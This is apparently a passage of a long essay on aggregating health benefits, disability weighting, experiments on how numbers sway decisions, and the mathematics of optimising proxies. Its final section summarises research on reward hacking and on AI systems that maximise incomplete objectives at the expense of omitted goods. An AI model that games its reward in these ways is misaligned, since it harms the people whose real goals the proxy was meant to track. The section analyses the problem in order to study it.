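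In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned the idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. *On Limited Aggregation* explains how it works. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the claims that count on each side, and help the side with the larger total.

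In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), Voorhoeve proposes counting a person's claim only if, looking at the choice from that person's point of view, we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We might sympathise with a man who saves his own legs rather than a stranger's life, but not with one who lets the stranger die to avoid a headache.

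Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, with strength measured only by units gained. The 800 claims of 0.05 units each then do not count against an operation worth 20 units, so the operation takes priority. But ten patients who would gain 4 units each all count, and their combined 40 units outweigh the operation's 20. The exact cutoff is hard to defend, because ten people who would gain 2.1 units each outweigh the operation, while a million who would gain 1.9 each do not count at all.

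Mann (2026) defends this position, which she calls the Relevance View, in a doctoral thesis. It fits what most people think about individual cases, but a health service would have trouble using it to make a ranked list. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* gives the typical judgements that we should save 20 arms before one life, and 20 fingers before one arm, but one life before any number of fingers. So 20 arms rank above a life, 400 fingers above 20 arms, and a life above 400 fingers. No list can put these three in order, because which benefits count depends on what else the money could be spent on.

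In 2018 Joe Horton posed what he called a fatal dilemma for such views. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation’s non-fatal non-dilemma*, explains it with two hospital wards competing for the same money. In the example, four lost limbs matter as much as one death, and four lost fingers as much as one case of paraplegia, but lost fingers never count against a death. Ward A has one dying patient and Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger, so A gets the money. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive at A, and five people who will each lose a limb arrive at B. Some versions of the view compare the five limbs with the death and the 1,000 fingers with the 100 cases of paraplegia. B wins both comparisons and gets the money, even though A's new patients are more numerous and worse off than B's.

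Hart calls this result terrible and rejects any version that leads to it. The remaining versions must accept the other half of the dilemma. If the groups were in separate wards with separate budgets, saving the five limbs would take priority over preventing the death, and saving the 1,000 fingers would take priority over preventing the 100 cases of paraplegia. But if the hospital moved the death and paraplegia groups into one ward and the limb and finger groups into another, the death and paraplegia ward would take priority.

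Hart thinks that is acceptable because the claims affect one another. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. Similarly, whether a lost finger counts depends on whether another patient is dying. The reply is coherent, but it means that who gets treated could change when managers merge two hospital budgets for reasons unrelated to how sick anyone is.

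### Small risks and repeated choices

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that risk makes every such middle position untenable. Most of us would drive to a shop to get somebody an aspirin, although there is a tiny chance that we will kill a stranger on the way. In a thought experiment, a corridor has a million buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives a stranger one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and at the end the holder of the winning ticket dies. Each press seems as acceptable as the drive. But pressing every button cures a million headaches and is certain to kill one person, which the middle position forbids. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, had found the same conflict and called it perplexing.

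Wu shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. In his example, a rescuer knows in advance that she will face three choices, all involving different people. She uses the earlier judgements about lives, arms and fingers.

| Day | What she saves | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Over the three days, she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had chosen the other option each day, she would have saved twice as many of each.

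Wu defends the middle position by denying that a series of acceptable choices must be acceptable as a whole. He compares such a series to choosing between coffee and tea when neither seems better, even with a dollar added to one of them. Someone could turn down coffee and a dollar for tea on Monday, and tea and a dollar for coffee on Tuesday. Both choices are reasonable, but she ends up with $2 less than if she had made the opposite choices, which would have given her the same drinks. This defense may be good enough for a person facing an emergency. But a health service knows that similar choices will come up every week and can plan for them together, so it has no good excuse for saving half as many people.

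Parfit later used repeated choices to defend counting small benefits. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out his example of a community of just over a million people, in which each person can get one extra year of life once. The alternative each time is to give one extra minute to each of the others. The year looks like the better choice each time, but if they always choose it, they all end up about a year worse off than if they had always chosen the minutes. Each person gains a year, which is only about half a million minutes, and gives up about a million minutes, or nearly two years.

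The same reasoning supports the 800 minor treatments if everyone is equally likely to need the operation. Suppose each of 800 people has a 1 in 800 chance of needing it. The operation is then worth 20/800, or 0.025 units, to each of them in advance, and the minor treatment is worth 0.05. Each would do better with the minor treatment, at least if they care only about the average result. But a child born with cystic fibrosis needs the expensive treatment from birth, so she gains nothing from the bargain. I think this is the best reason to call Oregon's ranking unfair to her, even if it would be a good deal for people whose risks are the same.

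### The disability objection

Suppose two patients have the same fatal illness, and treatment would give each of them 20 more years. One would be in full health, while the other uses a wheelchair. The survey weight for her health is 0.6, so her 20 years count as 12 units instead of 20. If the treatment costs £500,000, it costs £25,000 a unit for the first patient and about £41,700 for the second. NICE doesn't compare individual patients in this way, but the same arithmetic could count against a life-extending drug for a disease that also disables people.

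In "QALYfying the Value of Life" (1987), the philosopher John Harris described a "double jeopardy" in which a person has the bad luck to be disabled and then the health service gives her less chance of treatment because of it. Harris thought her life was as valuable as anyone's because she wanted to go on living as much as anyone did. He wanted health services to count people, not units or years. His argument also applies to age, and it would rule out giving donor livers to the patients with the most predicted life-years.

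Peter Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose to maximise units, since they would have more to gain by surviving in good health. That is doubtful, because a weight of 0.6 means that people would give up 8 of 20 years to spend the rest in full health. It doesn't follow that a woman who uses a wheelchair would accept a smaller chance of staying alive than anybody else.

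A harder problem for Harris's side is that raising the weight given to life with a disability lowers the value of a cure. At a weight of 0.6, curing the disability of someone who will live 20 years anyway is worth 8 units. At 0.8, saving her life is worth 16 units, but curing her is worth only 4. At 1, saving her life counts the same as saving anyone else's, but curing her is worth nothing. No single weight gives 20 units for saving her life and 8 for curing her.

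People with a disability often rate their health higher than the general public rates it, so part of the dispute is over whose ratings to use. Using disabled people's ratings would narrow the gap between the two patients, but would close it only if they rated their health as perfect.

### US law and equal life-years

Oregon ran into this objection with its revised list. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan as inconsistent with the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the ranking drew partly on a survey in which Oregonians had rated life with various disabilities. The state removed those ratings and won approval the next year. The 1990 draft had failed because many small benefits outweighed a life. The commission's new categories did not address the problem with the 1992 plan, which was that some people's lives seemed to carry less weight than others'.

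Congress later added its own limits. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-unit threshold that gives less value to a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars Medicare from using similar evidence when it negotiates drug prices. A 2024 federal rule bars health programs that receive federal money from denying care based on measures that give less value to extending disabled people's lives. These laws restrict only how public programs use the unit, so anyone may still calculate it.

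The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American group that assesses drug prices, publishes a second figure alongside the usual one. It counts every added year of life equally, and counts improvements in health only in years the patient would have lived anyway. In a simplified form, with a weight of 1 for each added year,

equal-value units = years added + improvement in weights over the years she would have lived anyway

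Saving the woman in the wheelchair now counts as 20 units, and curing someone who would have lived another 20 years anyway still counts as 8. But this measure leaves out health during the added years. If one drug adds ten years in constant pain, at a weight of 0.5, and another adds ten years at 0.9, both score 10, although any patient would choose the second. Anyone who looked only at this score would commit the McNamara fallacy by ignoring pain, which is a good reason to publish the quality-weighted figure as well.

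Equal life-years answer an objection to the weights, not to adding up benefits across people. The disability objection is about the weights because it arises with only two patients, before anyone adds benefits across people. Taurek objects to the adding itself, even when everyone is in perfect health. Harris's objection to counting years is also about what to count, since he did not object to saving more people instead of fewer. Equal life-years therefore don't change the £40,000 choice. The operation still adds 20 years and the 800 minor treatments still add up to 40 units, so the patient who needs the operation still doesn't get it.

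## Experiments: how people choose when some goods carry numbers

Kelman predicted that pricing a thing would make people value it less, and Sunstein expected a table of costs and benefits to correct people's errors of attention. Both are claims about how people think, so experimenters can test them. They usually give everyone the same choice, describe one part of it differently to different groups, and compare the groups' answers.

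### Numbers draw weight

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 such experiments with more than 23,000 people in *Does counting change what counts?* (Linda Chang, the lead author, is not the philosopher Ruth Chang.) In one, 1,000 people online chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, while the other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The share who chose the five-star hotel was 33% when the prices were numbers and 52% when the ratings were.

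The table shows seven more of these experiments. Each row gives the share of people who chose an option that was better than the alternative in one respect and worse in another.

| Choice | People | Its strong point in numbers | Its weak point in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee to promote | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% |
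| Worker to hire, for a real bonus | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, national sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Public park project | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% |

Chang and her colleagues call this "quantification fixation", and they tested several other explanations. People might misread the words or symbols, but the effect persisted in the conference experiment, where participants had a key showing that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. Numbers might seem more precise, but the effect also persisted in the intern experiment, which compared letter grades with ranges such as 93–97% instead of exact scores. People might also assume that whoever printed a number thought it important, but when the researchers asked another group which of two attributes mattered more, the answers hardly depended on which one was in numbers.

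The better explanation is that numbers are easy to compare. In the park experiment, the effect disappeared when people saw scores of 51/68 and 23/92, which are equal to 75/100 and 25/100 but harder to compare. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the fixation, but their skill with numbers made no detectable difference. This is a little worrying because government agencies tend to give their analysis to people who like numbers.

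In the promotion experiment's two other groups, both attributes were in the same form. When both were in words, 33% chose the employee with better prospects of advancement, and when both were in numbers, 28% did, a difference small enough to be chance. So the distortion came from giving numbers for only one attribute. This somewhat supports quantifying everything, but the experimenters already had a correct number for each attribute. If a hospital manager invents a figure for the families' time at the bedside, people may give it as much weight as a careful count of beds.

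The mistake can also cost money. In the hiring experiment, people earned a bonus that depended on how well their chosen worker did in a trivia game. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better than angle-judging scores did, and people who saw the angle scores as numbers earned 6% less.

These results fit only part of Yankelovich's description. People could always see the attribute without a number, and they gave it less weight without concluding that it didn't exist. None of the main experiments involved trading lives for money. Chang and her colleagues suspect that the effect might disappear or reverse in moral choices, where people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers.

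### When a measure replaces the goal

Accounting researchers call a manager's tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal "surrogation." Suppose an airline wants loyal customers and surveys them about food and punctuality but not lost luggage. A manager who surrogates will spend money on the food even if lost luggage is driving customers away, because she has come to think of loyalty as the survey score. Checking her figures for fraud won't reveal the problem, because she isn't making them up as an officer might invent enemy dead.

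In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found this tendency in two experiments. It was weaker when managers' pay depended on several measures of the same goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* reports that managers who helped choose the strategy were also less prone to it, perhaps because they had thought about what the measures were for.

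Askonas thought a secret body count would have stayed useful. A later study, *Surrogation*, suggests that secrecy might not have been enough, because the generals who read the count could still have mistaken it for progress. It found that the mere presence of a measure led managers to treat it as the goal, even when their pay didn't depend on it. It proposes that this happens because keeping the measure and the goal apart takes mental effort.

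### Taboo trade-offs

Putting a price on lives can also repel people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a value that a community treats as sacred, such as life or justice, for an ordinary one, such as money.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes a study from the early 1990s of 127 students recruited from political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged routine purchases, such as a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 2.7 for the routine purchases and 4.5 for the taboo ones. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded the taboo purchases.

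In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. The researchers call this a tragic trade-off because he had to weigh one life against another. They also varied what Robert chose and how long he thought about it. The table gives average outrage on the same scale.

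| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over $1 million | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| $1 million over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People thought better of Robert for agonising over which of the two boys to save, but worse of him for agonising when the choice involved money, even if he saved Johnny. Officials who want to stay popular therefore have a reason not to be seen deliberating over the cost of a life-saving treatment.

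If the $1 million would otherwise save other patients, Robert's choice is tragic rather than taboo. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as tragic or routine. This supports Solow's advice to read "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice", but such a description can also lead people to accept a bad trade.

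The student experiment also bears on Kelman's thermometer argument. The researchers asked how willing the students were to campaign against a law that would allow the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives averaged about 4.4 out of 7 if they answered this first, and 5.6 if they had already read the list of taboo purchases. Reading the list made them more willing to campaign, which is the opposite of what Kelman predicted. But he was worried about the effect of living with such prices for years, which a one-session experiment can't test.

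### Mock juries and the firm that did the sum

After the verdicts against Ford and General Motors, the economist W. Kip Viscusi wanted to know whether a better analysis would have protected the companies. In *Corporate risk analysis*, he argued that liability should depend on the safety decision a firm made, and that analysing that decision beforehand shouldn't count as reckless.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises two studies of punitive damages. In the first, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had rejected a safer electrical system. The system would have cost $400 a vehicle, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per death prevented. The victims' families had already won $800,000 in compensation. Each participant read one version of what the company had done before rejecting the system,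 then decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. The second study, with 206 people, tested two more versions.

| What the company did | Share who awarded punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | no lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
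| Explained how such analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The federal car safety agency itself used the $3 million figure at the time. A company that valued lives almost four times as highly as the courts had faced a median award almost three times as large. Viscusi guesses that the mock jurors treated the company's figure as a floor. They may have reasoned that if the company already counted a death as a $3 million loss and still didn't fix the car, it would take a bigger penalty to change its behavior.

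In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted the findings but doubted Viscusi's explanation that they came from hindsight bias. This is the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight alone doesn't explain why the groups differed. MacCoun suggested that jurors may disagree with risk analysts about what deserves blame. Tetlock's hospital experiment fits this view, since people condemned Robert partly for weighing the money at all. If MacCoun is right, teaching jurors about probability won't change their verdicts much.

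Either way, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to put such an analysis in writing, because the analysis may increase the damages if the company expects to reject some safety measures. Even the company that explained itself well did only slightly better than the one that had never done an analysis. The gap between 76% and 85% may be due to chance, because the two figures come from separate studies with roughly a hundred people in each group.

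But a company that avoids the analysis because of how jurors would react also won't find out which repairs are worth making. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million per death, preventing ten deaths is worth $142 million, far more than the $40 million repair even after allowing for inflation, so the company should fix the car.

There is weak evidence that companies have learned this lesson. Viscusi found no recent risk analyses by General Motors of its faulty ignition switches, which led to a large recall, and the review the company commissioned didn't report any. But a company that fears juries may also hide its analyses. Viscusi proposes protecting an analysis in court if it follows federal methods, uses the Department of Transportation's price and finds that a repair isn't worth its cost. The company could then use the analysis in its defence, but the plaintiffs couldn't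 introduce it. A company that skipped a repair its own analysis supported would get no protection.

This would reduce the penalty for doing the calculation, but the company would still choose most of the numbers in it. A rule about the price per life wouldn't have prevented Ivey's mistake of counting only one year of deaths. Viscusi also suggests that companies could file their analyses with the department for review, and staff there might catch such mistakes if they had time to read the analyses.

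### When the number of victims hardly matters

The psychologist Paul Slovic has for decades studied the opposite problem, in which large numbers have too little effect. In "Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life" (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The grant therefore came to about $1,111 per life saved in the first case and $100 in the second.

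People may have been judging how well the institute did its job, since saving 9,000 people out of 290,000 can look like failure. But a government that funded research on that basis would turn down a cheap chance to save 50,000 people because too many others would still die.

Slovic also worked on a famous study of identified victims, "Sympathy and Callousness" (2007). Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid about 120 people $5 each to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.17. Careful thought seemed to make people less generous to Rokia. When the researchers first told people about the bias towards identified victims, gifts to her fell to $1.36, but gifts in response to the statistics barely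 changed.

This result hasn't held up well. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's 2016 review of 41 studies found an average correlation of just 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment online with about 1,000 people and found no difference in donations between people shown the girl and people shown the statistics. The donations were imaginary, which may have weakened the effect, but the original groups were so small that a large difference between them could have been partly luck.

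Maier and his colleagues think their result is better described as insensitivity to scale, since people gave about the same for one child as for millions. That still supports using arithmetic, because multiplying the number of deaths by a fixed value makes 200 deaths count twice as much as 100, even if nobody feels the difference.

Numbers can have too much influence on a hotel booking and too little on a donation. One possible reason for the difference is that Chang and her colleagues told people the range of prices and ratings, so people knew that a 5 was the highest rating a hotel could get. A donor has no such scale for judging whether three million hungry children is a lot.

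### Formulas against experts

Another line of research seems to favor relying on what we can measure. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared expert predictions with very simple formulas. To predict students' grades, for example, one can take a few facts, such as test scores and earlier marks, put each on a common scale and add them up with equal weights:

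score = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ

Here *z*₁ is how far a student is above or below the average on the first fact, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much students vary. A fact that predicts lower grades gets a minus sign.

In one of Dawes's examples, judges at the University of Illinois predicted graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while an equal-weight formula using the same information reached 0.60. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them consistently. The formula still depended on human judgement, because someone had to choose what went into it.

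William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules in medicine, psychology and related fields. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16%, depending on the cutoff. Experts did worse relative to the rules when they had information from interviews. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies of hiring and admissions. Predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with actual performance when a rule combined the information, and at 0.28 when experts did.

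These studies suggest that using an interviewer's impression of an applicant often makes predictions worse, even though it is the kind of evidence a critic of numbers would want to protect. This doesn't contradict the experiments on quantification fixation. Researchers can tell whether the expert or the formula was right only if somebody has recorded the outcome, such as a grade or a diagnosis. The studies therefore show that we can often ignore unmeasured evidence when predicting a measured outcome, but they can't show that we may ignore an unmeasured good that is part of what we want.

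In the hospital with the two ward policies, a formula might predict each patient's discharge date better than an experienced nurse. If so, the hospital should use it to plan its beds. But the hospital could not determine from its bed-day records, however accurate, whether freeing another 20 bed-days is worth sending the families away.

Researchers can sometimes measure goods that seem intangible. Dawes described a formula that predicted how happy a marriage was by subtracting the couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. The researchers could test the formula because they had asked the couples how happy they were.

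### Ministers, juries and generals

Most people in Chang's experiments earned 32 or 40 cents for a survey that took two or three minutes, whereas a minister has advisers, more time and opponents who will point out what she missed. Still, experience in office doesn't seem to remove such biases. In experiments that Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported in 2018, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were strongly affected by how the researchers described a risk, and were more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep spending on a failing project.

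The evidence on juries is closer to the real decision but still incomplete. MacCoun warns that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in actual trials. Viscusi's participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers for both sides and then argue with each other. Discussion may not lead to smaller awards, since David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied about 500 mock juries in 2000 and found that deliberation tended to raise the damages.

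Leaving the decision to judges might not help much either. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors did. But Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticised an earlier comparison by Viscusi and Reid Hastie. According to MacCoun, Lempert argued that their data showed roughly equal hindsight bias between judges and jurors once one allowed for differences in method.

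Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, identified 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more, 95% of them made by juries. They also found that juries were more likely than judges to award punitive damages in 1996 state court data. But this evidence from real verdicts is not conclusive, because the cases that go to juries may differ from those that go to judges, whereas Viscusi's experiment changed only the story about the company.

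Generals are the hardest to study this way, because an online survey can't reproduce a colonel's six months in command or a promotion that depends on the body count he reports. But the experiments have a comparison group that faced the same choice without the number, which the history of Vietnam lacks. Government agencies could make the same comparison with their own staff. For example, the EPA could give half its officials a summary like its turbine analysis, with only the costs in dollars, give the other half a version that includes an estimate of deaths, and see whether both groups recommend the same rule.

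## Mathematical results: what maximising one measure does to the rest

The people in those experiments let a number influence a single choice. A manager with a target, or a computer program with an objective, makes repeated choices to raise the number as far as possible. We can work out the results mathematically once we specify how the measured good depends on the others.

### Ten units of effort

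Suppose a team has ten units of effort to divide between a measured good, *x*, and an unmeasured one, *y*. The true value is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of effort on either good adds less than the one before. The team starts with 2 units on *x* and 8 on *y*, and its manager rewards only *x*.

| Measured good *x* | Unmeasured good *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
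| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving effort to *x* helps at first, because the team had neglected it. The true value peaks at an even split and then falls, dropping below its starting level once *x* gets more than 8 units of effort. By the end, the measure has risen fivefold and the true value is a quarter lower than at the start. Anyone who compared the two early on would have seen them rise together and concluded that the target was working.

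The damage follows from assuming that both goods draw on the same effort and that each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last. If the true value were *x* + *y*, it would stay at 10 however the team divided its effort, and maximising *x* would do no harm.

### Rewards for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone who has two tasks when only one has a measurable result. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or clear writing, and she has limited time to teach them all.

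Her wage is a fixed sum plus *a* for each point of the measured result. The best *a* is the one that leaves the most for employer and teacher together, after subtracting the cost of her effort and of an unpredictable wage. In simplified notation, it is

*a* = (*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂) / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × *c*)

*B*₁ is the value of another unit of measured effort, *B*₂ the value of another unit of unmeasured effort, and *k* the number of unmeasured units that each extra measured unit displaces. In the denominator, *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the random error in the measure, and *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes tiresome.

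Suppose a unit of test preparation, which is measured, is worth 10, and a unit of other teaching, which is not, is worth 15. If the two tasks don't compete, *k* is 0 and the employer should pay up to 10 a point. If each unit of test preparation displaces 0.6 units of other teaching, the numerator is 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, and the best reward falls to 1 at most. If it displaces 0.8 units, the numerator is negative, and the employer would do better to discourage test preparation. If the tasks help each other, *k* is negative, and the reward should be stronger than the test results alone would justify.

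In another case, a fixed wage is best even if the worker doesn't mind risk. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not how much care he takes, and a job done with no care is worthless. The builder can spend each hour on either speed or care. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, he puts every hour into speed and none into care. If she pays him nothing extra, he has no reason to favor either and will divide his time as she asks.

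The proof relies on the assumption that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Someone who would otherwise do nothing needs some reward, even a distorting one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence that firms behave roughly as the model predicts. In American fast food, franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no bonus on sales or profit. Unlike the manager, the franchisee bears the loss if he ruins the restaurant's long-term value. A colonel in Vietnam was closer to a manager on a large bonus, since someone else would take over the village and deal with any lasting damage.

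*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, because both have to turn what they want into a rule that someone or something else will follow. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also connects the problem to Holmstrom and Milgrom's work. But the fixed wage is hard to apply to AI, because a program that learns only from its reward learns nothing if every action earns the same reward.

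### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine an incomplete objective. The person always wants more of each of several goods, but resources are limited, so the goods can't all grow without end. The objective covers only some of these goods, and the person never changes it. The machine keeps increasing the objective until it can go no further.

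The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The site's true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the site's program maximises only revenue and engagement. If it reduces the other two equally, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0. In the paper's own simulation, the site ends up worse off than it began, whichever two of the four the designers measure.

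If the machine reaches a stable state, every good left out of its measure is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose one of these goods were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured good, and raise its score, so the state would not be stable.

Low amounts of an omitted good may be acceptable, so this doesn't yet show that the person loses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which they do. It applies to any chosen level of true value, however low, if the possible states of the world that are at least that good are bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. One of these states then has the highest score on the machine's objective. But the machine can get a higher score by taking a bit more from an omitted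 good, as long as that good can be reduced further. The new state must be worse than the chosen level, because it scores higher than every state that is at least that good. So maximising the objective takes the person below the chosen level.

The theorem depends on the boundedness condition. If the true value is *x* + *y*, the budget is 10 and *y* can become negative without limit, the machine can reach *x* = 1,000 and *y* = −990 and leave the person exactly as well off as before. The theorem doesn't apply in this case, because extra *x* always makes up for lost *y*. It applies when each extra unit of a good matters less to people the more they already have, as with money and most other things.

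For the loss to be large, the omitted good must also be able to fall a long way. In the effort example, *y* stops at zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16. A ward that ignores families can at worst admit none of them, which is bad but limited. The loss can be much larger when an objective omits the safety of a city's water supply.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

A designer might hope to avoid all this by choosing a proxy that never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a complete rule for what to do in every situation a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

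proxy score of A < proxy score of B, but true value of A > true value of B

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. A reward that covers only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, so it is a hackable proxy. A reward that covers the attic and the bedroom is safe, because ignoring the kitchen can turn a real difference into a tie but never reverses one.

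That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 1 against 0.9, but its true value is lower, 1 against 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal case. When a robot can vary its behavior by arbitrarily small amounts, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The idea of the proof is to mix policies. If both rewards are scaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 100, some policy might score 40 on the proxy and 60 on the true reward. A robot that flips a coin between the best and worst policies averages 50 on both, so switching to the coin flip from that policy raises the proxy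 but lowers the true reward. Such reversals are impossible only if each policy scores the same on both scales.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because such policies can still vary slightly. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful and safe proxy usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition for when one does. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either in the true order or in reverse, so no safe simplification is possible.

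These results show that safety is hard to guarantee, but they don't show that harm is likely. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and no training process would find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that solution badly.

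*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a system hacks its reward only if it ends up worse than an ordinary starting behavior, such as typical human driving. The proxy in the effort example is hackable by Skalse's definition because going from 5 to 7 units of *x* lowers the true value. Under the looser definition, going to 7 units isn't hacking because the team is still better off than at the start, but going to 10 is.

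### Four ways a proxy can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways proxies fail into four kinds, which Thomas and Uminsky summarise in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020).

In *regressional* failure, the proxy contains error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for large errors. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in exam scores, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. This happens even if no one changes their behaviour in response to the measure.

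*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the usual range no longer holds at the extremes. True value rises with *x* between 2 and 5 units, but a manager who has seen only that range can't tell what happens at 10.

*Causal* failure comes from changing something that is correlated with the result but doesn't cause it. For example, patients with many visitors may go home sooner because they have family to look after them there. If so, a hospital won't free beds by extending its visiting hours.

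The last kind is *adversarial*, where people game the measure. Thomas and Uminsky report that after England's health service set waiting-time targets for emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances or put them on trolleys in corridors and called the trolleys beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been.

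Leaving a good out of the measure doesn't exactly fit any of these types, but it makes extremal failure much more likely and lets people game the measure by taking effort away from that good.

### Can one number express any goal?

All of these results concern maximising the wrong number, but some researchers think a right one always exists. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. Their reward is a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of several objectives.

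Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weights can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose the designers of a self-driving taxi have three programs. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third program's weighted total is always 4 and at least one of the others always gets 5 or more, so no weights will select the balanced program.

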